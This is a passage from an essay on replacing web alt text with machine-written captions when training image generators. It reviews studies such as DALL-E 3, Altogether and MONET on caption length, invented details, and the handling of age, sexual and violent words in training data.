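The photo of the Ducati with "Bedroom Furniture" in its alt text was among the recaptioned images. Its new short caption, "A green benelli motorcycle", leaves out the furniture but gets the make wrong.

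### DALL-E 3

OpenAI used the same idea for DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), Betker, Goh and colleagues complain that alt text often contains advertisements. In one of their examples, the alt text for a photo of a bathtub consists of "now at" and the address of an online plumbing shop. Their captioner wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor".

"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" compares three image models, one trained on the original captions, one on 95% short machine captions, and one on 95% long machine captions. Both models trained on machine captions got slightly higher CLIP scores than the first when the prompts were original captions, and markedly higher scores when the prompts were long machine captions. The paper also compares blends with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long machine captions. The researchers dropped the 65% blend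 midway because it was far behind, and among the rest, CLIP scores rose with the share of machine captions. DALL-E 3 was trained on the 95% blend.

The remaining 5% of human text guards against unnoticed patterns in the captioner's output, such as starting every caption with "a". An image model can come to depend on such a pattern and then perform badly on prompts that lack it. Training on long captions also makes the model depend on long prompts, so OpenAI uses GPT-4 to expand short requests before passing them to DALL-E 3.

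Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so its lead over DALL-E 2 does not measure the effect of the captions. The experiments with otherwise identical models do measure that effect, but only through CLIP scores. CLIP was also trained on web captions, so its scores are unlikely to reveal errors that CLIP itself makes.

### Captions with new habits

Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, tested whether longer captions are always better. They trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million LAION images and changed only the captions. Then they generated pictures from more than 1,000 prompts, each written at four lengths.

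Training on long captions from InternVL2, the strongest captioner, made the model follow prompts of every length better. Training on long captions from two weaker captioners made it follow very short prompts less well than training on the original alt text did. All the long captions made the pictures less attractive, and the model trained on alt text made the most attractive pictures overall. For short prompts, the model trained on InternVL2's long captions tended to produce similar pictures with plain gray backgrounds. Brack and colleagues explain that a model trained on captions that mention everything makes the most generic choice for anything a prompt leaves out.

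Varying caption length at random largely solved this. It gave the best prompt following and closed most of the gap in attractiveness. A more elaborate way of adding variety, having the captioner write as one of 20 characters such as a photographer or a biologist, made the image model much worse at following prompts.

For prompts naming occupations, training on machine captions also brought the share of men in the generated images close to their share in the training images. Training on the original alt text, which mentions men less often, shifted the share less. All the models were trained on the same pictures, so this is direct evidence that replacing captions can change what a model draws for a given word. But the model trained on alt text did not simply reproduce the gender balance of its captions, and the researchers call the relationship complex.

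Some developers give captions a fixed structure. Merchant and colleagues used a captioning model to describe 19 million images from Re-LAION-5B in four parts: subject, setting, aesthetics and camera. They compared image models trained on these captions with models trained on the same captions with the parts shuffled. The fixed order raised a score for how well pictures match their prompts from 0.856 to 0.863 for one model and from 0.812 to 0.828 for another. These gains are small, and the experiment did not compare the structured captions with alt text. The team also dropped very bright images, partly to reduce the number of pictures from product stores.

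Machine-written captions also repeat stock phrases, which few people use in prompts. Oh and colleagues audited public collections of machine captions and found that every caption they checked in PixelProse opened with a phrase like "The image shows". In PD12M, another collection, the 100 most common five-word openings accounted for 91% of the captions.

Oh and colleagues instead told their captioner to write the way a user writes a prompt, starting with the main subject. This added between 3.0 and 3.6 correct details to the first 64 words of each caption compared with a plain request for a detailed caption, according to AI models that checked the captions against the images. The captioner was the same in both cases, so whoever writes its instructions gains some of the influence over words that sellers used to have.

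### Recent datasets and models

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, attributes the past two years' progress more to better captions than to new model designs. One of its examples is Z-Image, which has 6 billion parameters and competes with models of more than 20 billion. Z-Image's developers also selected their data carefully, so better captions don't fully explain its performance.

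*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 103.8 million images, most of them from LAION and similar collections. The team used four captioning models because a single one would bias the text toward its own style. One writes short captions similar to users' prompts, and the other three write long descriptions. Recaptioning took 79% of the roughly 175,000 GPU-hours required for the dataset.

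The MONET team also removed 2.42 million images that came from a list of websites including Shutterstock, Getty and other stock providers. It excluded these sites because of their restrictive terms, not because of caption quality. A model trained on MONET therefore learns the agencies' wording mostly indirectly, through whatever the captioning models picked up from stock titles.

*SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a two-stage captioning process for the data used in the final phase of training. A model first records tags, safety attributes, any text in the image, and an initial caption in two languages, then rewrites the caption using the image and these notes. The tags are supposed to include the picture's "likely use case when obvious". Stock contributors do something similar when they add keywords for buyers, but here nobody earns money by adding extra words.

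### What the person who posted the picture knows

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Altogether*, argue against discarding alt text because the person who posts an image is probably the best expert on what it shows. In their example, the alt text is "common iguana, 06/01/2004", while a captioning model or someone hired to describe the photo might write "lizard".

Xu and colleagues therefore built a captioner that reads the alt text along with the image. They trained it on 23,000 images for which people had corrected and extended the alt text in two rounds. For a photo of an owl, the captioner gave the wrong species without alt text, but the right one when the alt text mentioned the great gray owl. When the alt text mentioned a bird and a dog, the captioner left out the dog.

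This could have produced "Ducati" without the furniture. But the argument holds only if the poster wants to describe the picture. The poster often knows the most about the picture but also has the strongest motive to misuse a word. A stock contributor, for example, may know that a model is unmarried and still add "husband" to his photo.

One of the team's tests suggests that false alt text can make machine-written captions worse. The captions scored 33.3 for their match with the image when the captioner was given the correct alt text, 32.4 when it was given none, and 29.4 when it was given alt text from a random other image. The random text caused a smaller loss when the captions were compared with human-written ones. Those errors were easy to spot because they had nothing to do with the picture, but the captioner has no way to check a plausible word like "husband" on a photo of a couple.

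In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2024) give a different reason to keep web text. In a sample of 17,500 images, alt text named more distinct things than machine captions did. They warn that rewriting a dataset with a few captioners may reduce its diversity. They also trained image models on several kinds of captions and tested the models with GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers, colors and positions.

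| Training captions | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Alt text | 62.3 |
| Short machine captions | 66.1 |
| Short machine captions and alt text | 65.5 |
| Long machine captions | 59.1 |
| Long machine captions and alt text | 67.4 |

Long captions did worst alone and best combined with alt text. In a further test, the GenEval score peaked when half the captions were long machine captions and half were alt text. That share of machine captions is far below OpenAI's 95% and the 100% that Xu and colleagues recommend. They call OpenAI's remaining 5% unnecessary, although their models scored the same with 95% and 100%.

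The different tests may explain the disagreement. OpenAI used CLIP scores, as did Xu and colleagues, and both found the largest gains with long prompts, whereas GenEval's prompts are short. The model that Lai and colleagues trained only on long captions did worse than the alt-text model even at drawing a single object, which fits the trouble with short prompts that Brack and colleagues found. If so, alt text may help partly because it is short, and its wording may matter less. The short machine captions did well without any alt text, which supports this.

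Web captions are harder to replace when training CLIP. Lai and colleagues got the best results when 40% to 50% of the captions were alt text, and Xu and colleagues when 85% were. Developers who want a good CLIP model therefore have reason to keep training it on web captions, and filters that use CLIP to check whether captions match images will keep learning from sellers' captions.

### Invented details

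Captioners also describe things that aren't there. Betker and colleagues report that their captioner often made up the species of a plant or bird, which made DALL-E 3 unreliable for such terms. In *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026), Adobe researchers still list invented details among the main weaknesses of captioners and say that the mismatched captions make image models worse.

In the draft paper *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024), Yu, Yang and colleagues tried to measure this. They took 400,000 images with human-written text from Conceptual Captions and a similar dataset, and had two captioning models describe them again. GPT-4o then checked a sample for objects that the captions mentioned but the images didn't show.

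| Captions | Objects mentioned per caption | Share not in the image | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.1 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA | 6.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 6.5 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The last column gives the share of pictures that correctly showed a requested position, color, number or feature. Machine captions had about the same error rate per object as the originals, but because they mention three times as many objects, each contains about one invented object on average. Models trained on machine captions still followed prompts better, and the captioner with the higher error rate produced the better model. The extra correct details apparently outweighed the invented ones.

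The errors persisted as training went on. Yu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different captions for the same images and compared their predictions throughout. The difference grew at first and then stayed level.

They also found that invented words tend to be ones the captioner would predict from the preceding text alone. Giving such words less weight in training raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for both captioners, though with 800 test prompts, that could be chance. The pattern matters more for concept boundaries than the gain does, because it makes the errors systematic. A captioner that predicts a sink in every kitchen will keep adding sinks to kitchen captions, much as a contributor adds "husband" to photos of couples.

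### Correcting text with a model that learned from it

Captioning models get much of their knowledge from the kind of web captions they are supposed to replace. OpenAI first trained its captioner on the image-caption pairs in its own dataset. Xu and colleagues built theirs on a CLIP model and 22 million images with alt text. Nicolas Müller, the researcher Metaphysic interviewed, doubts that a model can correct labels it learned from.

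Captioners trained on web captions don't always inherit their errors. Segalis and colleagues note that such captioners still produce highly accurate captions, and their raters clearly preferred the machine captions to alt text. Betker and colleagues suggest that recaptioning works as a kind of averaging. A captioner writes what usually appears in captions of similar images, so rare mistakes drop out.

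Averaging, however, reinforces common mistakes. Suppose a captioner writes a word only when more than half of the web captions for that kind of image use it. It would never write "husband" if 30% of the captions for photos of couples contained the word, but would write it for every couple if 70% did. Real captioners compose whole sentences and don't follow such a strict rule, but any method that prefers likely text tends to drop rare words and overuse common ones. Recaptioning would then remove the unusual furniture terms and reinforce the errors that most sellers make.

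The same rule makes omission worse. If only 10% of the captions for photos with a wheelchair mention it, the captioner leaves it out every time. OpenAI saw something like this after the first round of training, when its captioner tended to leave out details, as the web captions had. Further training on a small set of detailed captions fixed that.

New examples can therefore correct what a captioner learned from web captions, but only for what they cover. A hundred captions can teach it to mention backgrounds and colors, but few of them will contain "girl" or "woman", so they can hardly teach it where one ends and the other begins. For such words, the captioner will presumably keep the boundary it learned from the web.

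Even with new captions, the image model may still be influenced by web text through its text encoder. Stable Diffusion reads prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which learned from web captions before any recaptioning took place. Segalis and colleagues retrained both this encoder and the network that draws the picture. Retraining the encoder alone raised a score for whether requested objects appear from 78.9 to 80.2. Retraining the drawing network alone raised it to 82.2, and retraining both raised it to 84.3. The encoder can evidently learn from new captions, but the score covers 80 everyday objects and does not test words such as "Latina".

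DALL-E 3 uses T5, a text encoder trained on text without images, so its training never paired sellers' words with their pictures. But the training text came from web pages, where the same words can appear near sexual terms.

### Age words

One of the LAION images that Brack and colleagues used shows a distant figure on a cliff. Its original caption begins with a wallpaper website's name, which includes the words "Alone Girl", followed by search terms such as "Nature", "Landscape" and "Norway". The weakest of their three captioners called the figure a man, the next a person, and the strongest "a lone figure". Recaptioning removed "Girl", an age word that nothing in the other descriptions supports, although the weakest captioner's "man" is a guess.

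Captioners also add age words. Segalis and colleagues show an image whose alt text is a garbled sentence about learning anatomy and whose new caption is "A girl making a human skeleton model". The word "girl" supplies a missing detail if the subject is a child, but if she is a college student, it repeats the loose usage that stock agencies allow.

The best measured evidence that a model can do better than web text comes from tests by Creţu and colleagues. LLaVA found more than twice as many of the children as a list of age words did, though with more false alarms. But LLaVA was asked directly about children, and a captioner given no such question may still leave out the child next to a stranded whale.

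A machine captioner has to judge age from appearance, while a stock contributor can look it up on the model release. For adults who look young, a good stock caption may therefore be more accurate than a machine caption. To test this directly, someone could run several captioners on Kireev and colleagues' 10,000 labeled pictures and count how often each uses a child word for pictures with and without children.

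### Sexual and violent words

Recaptioning most clearly helps with harmless photos that have sexual alt text, such as the photos of schoolgirls that Birhane and colleagues found, because it replaces the text and keeps the photo. But if the developer still uses the original captions a random 5% of the time, the model will train on the sexual text about once in every 20 times it trains on that photo. Checking the alt text for sexual content before mixing it in would avoid this.

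The effect of machine-written captions on a word that ordinary captions leave out depends on whether the captioner uses it. In the earlier example, adult sites supplied 200 of the 300 "Latina" captions, although 5,000 everyday photos showed Latina women. Suppose the developer keeps all the images and 5% of the old captions. If the new captions never mention ethnicity, only about 15 "Latina" captions remain in each pass through the data, and two-thirds of them still come from adult sites. If the captioner uses the word for one in ten of the women in both groups, the adult sites' share falls to 6% of about 509 captions. However, the new ethnicity labels, like those for age, would be guesses.

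The published experiments can't settle how recaptioning affects sexual words. Segalis and colleagues used only images that LAION had tagged as unlikely to be sexual, and Brack and colleagues removed potentially sexual images before training. Aubin and colleagues dropped an image if any of their detectors flagged it.

DALL-E 3 shows that machine captions don't solve the problem by themselves. An early version sometimes produced suggestive pictures, mostly of women, from harmless prompts, including one about a person enjoying a picnic. By default, it also drew people who looked mainly white, female and young. OpenAI added a classifier that steers the model away from suggestive pictures, and they then appeared for 0.7% of prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI did not test whether the captions had contributed to the problem. The training images or the remaining web text could also explain it.

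A captioner that avoids sexual or violent language could even cause such errors. It might describe an explicit photo as "a woman relaxing on a bed", or a photo of a body after a shooting as "a man lying on the ground". Such captions omit the explicit word and over-extend the polite one. If the images stay in the dataset, the model learns to connect harmless phrases with them. How often this happens in the datasets described here is unknown, but the risk is a good reason to filter the images before recaptioning them.

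Violent words with harmless meanings are an easier case. A captioner would probably describe a head shot as a portrait, so "shot" would appear less often in captions of harmless pictures, and a caption-based filter would wrongly flag fewer of them. The drawback is the same as with the iguana. A photographer who types "head shot" wants a particular kind of portrait, and the model can learn the term only if some captions still use it.
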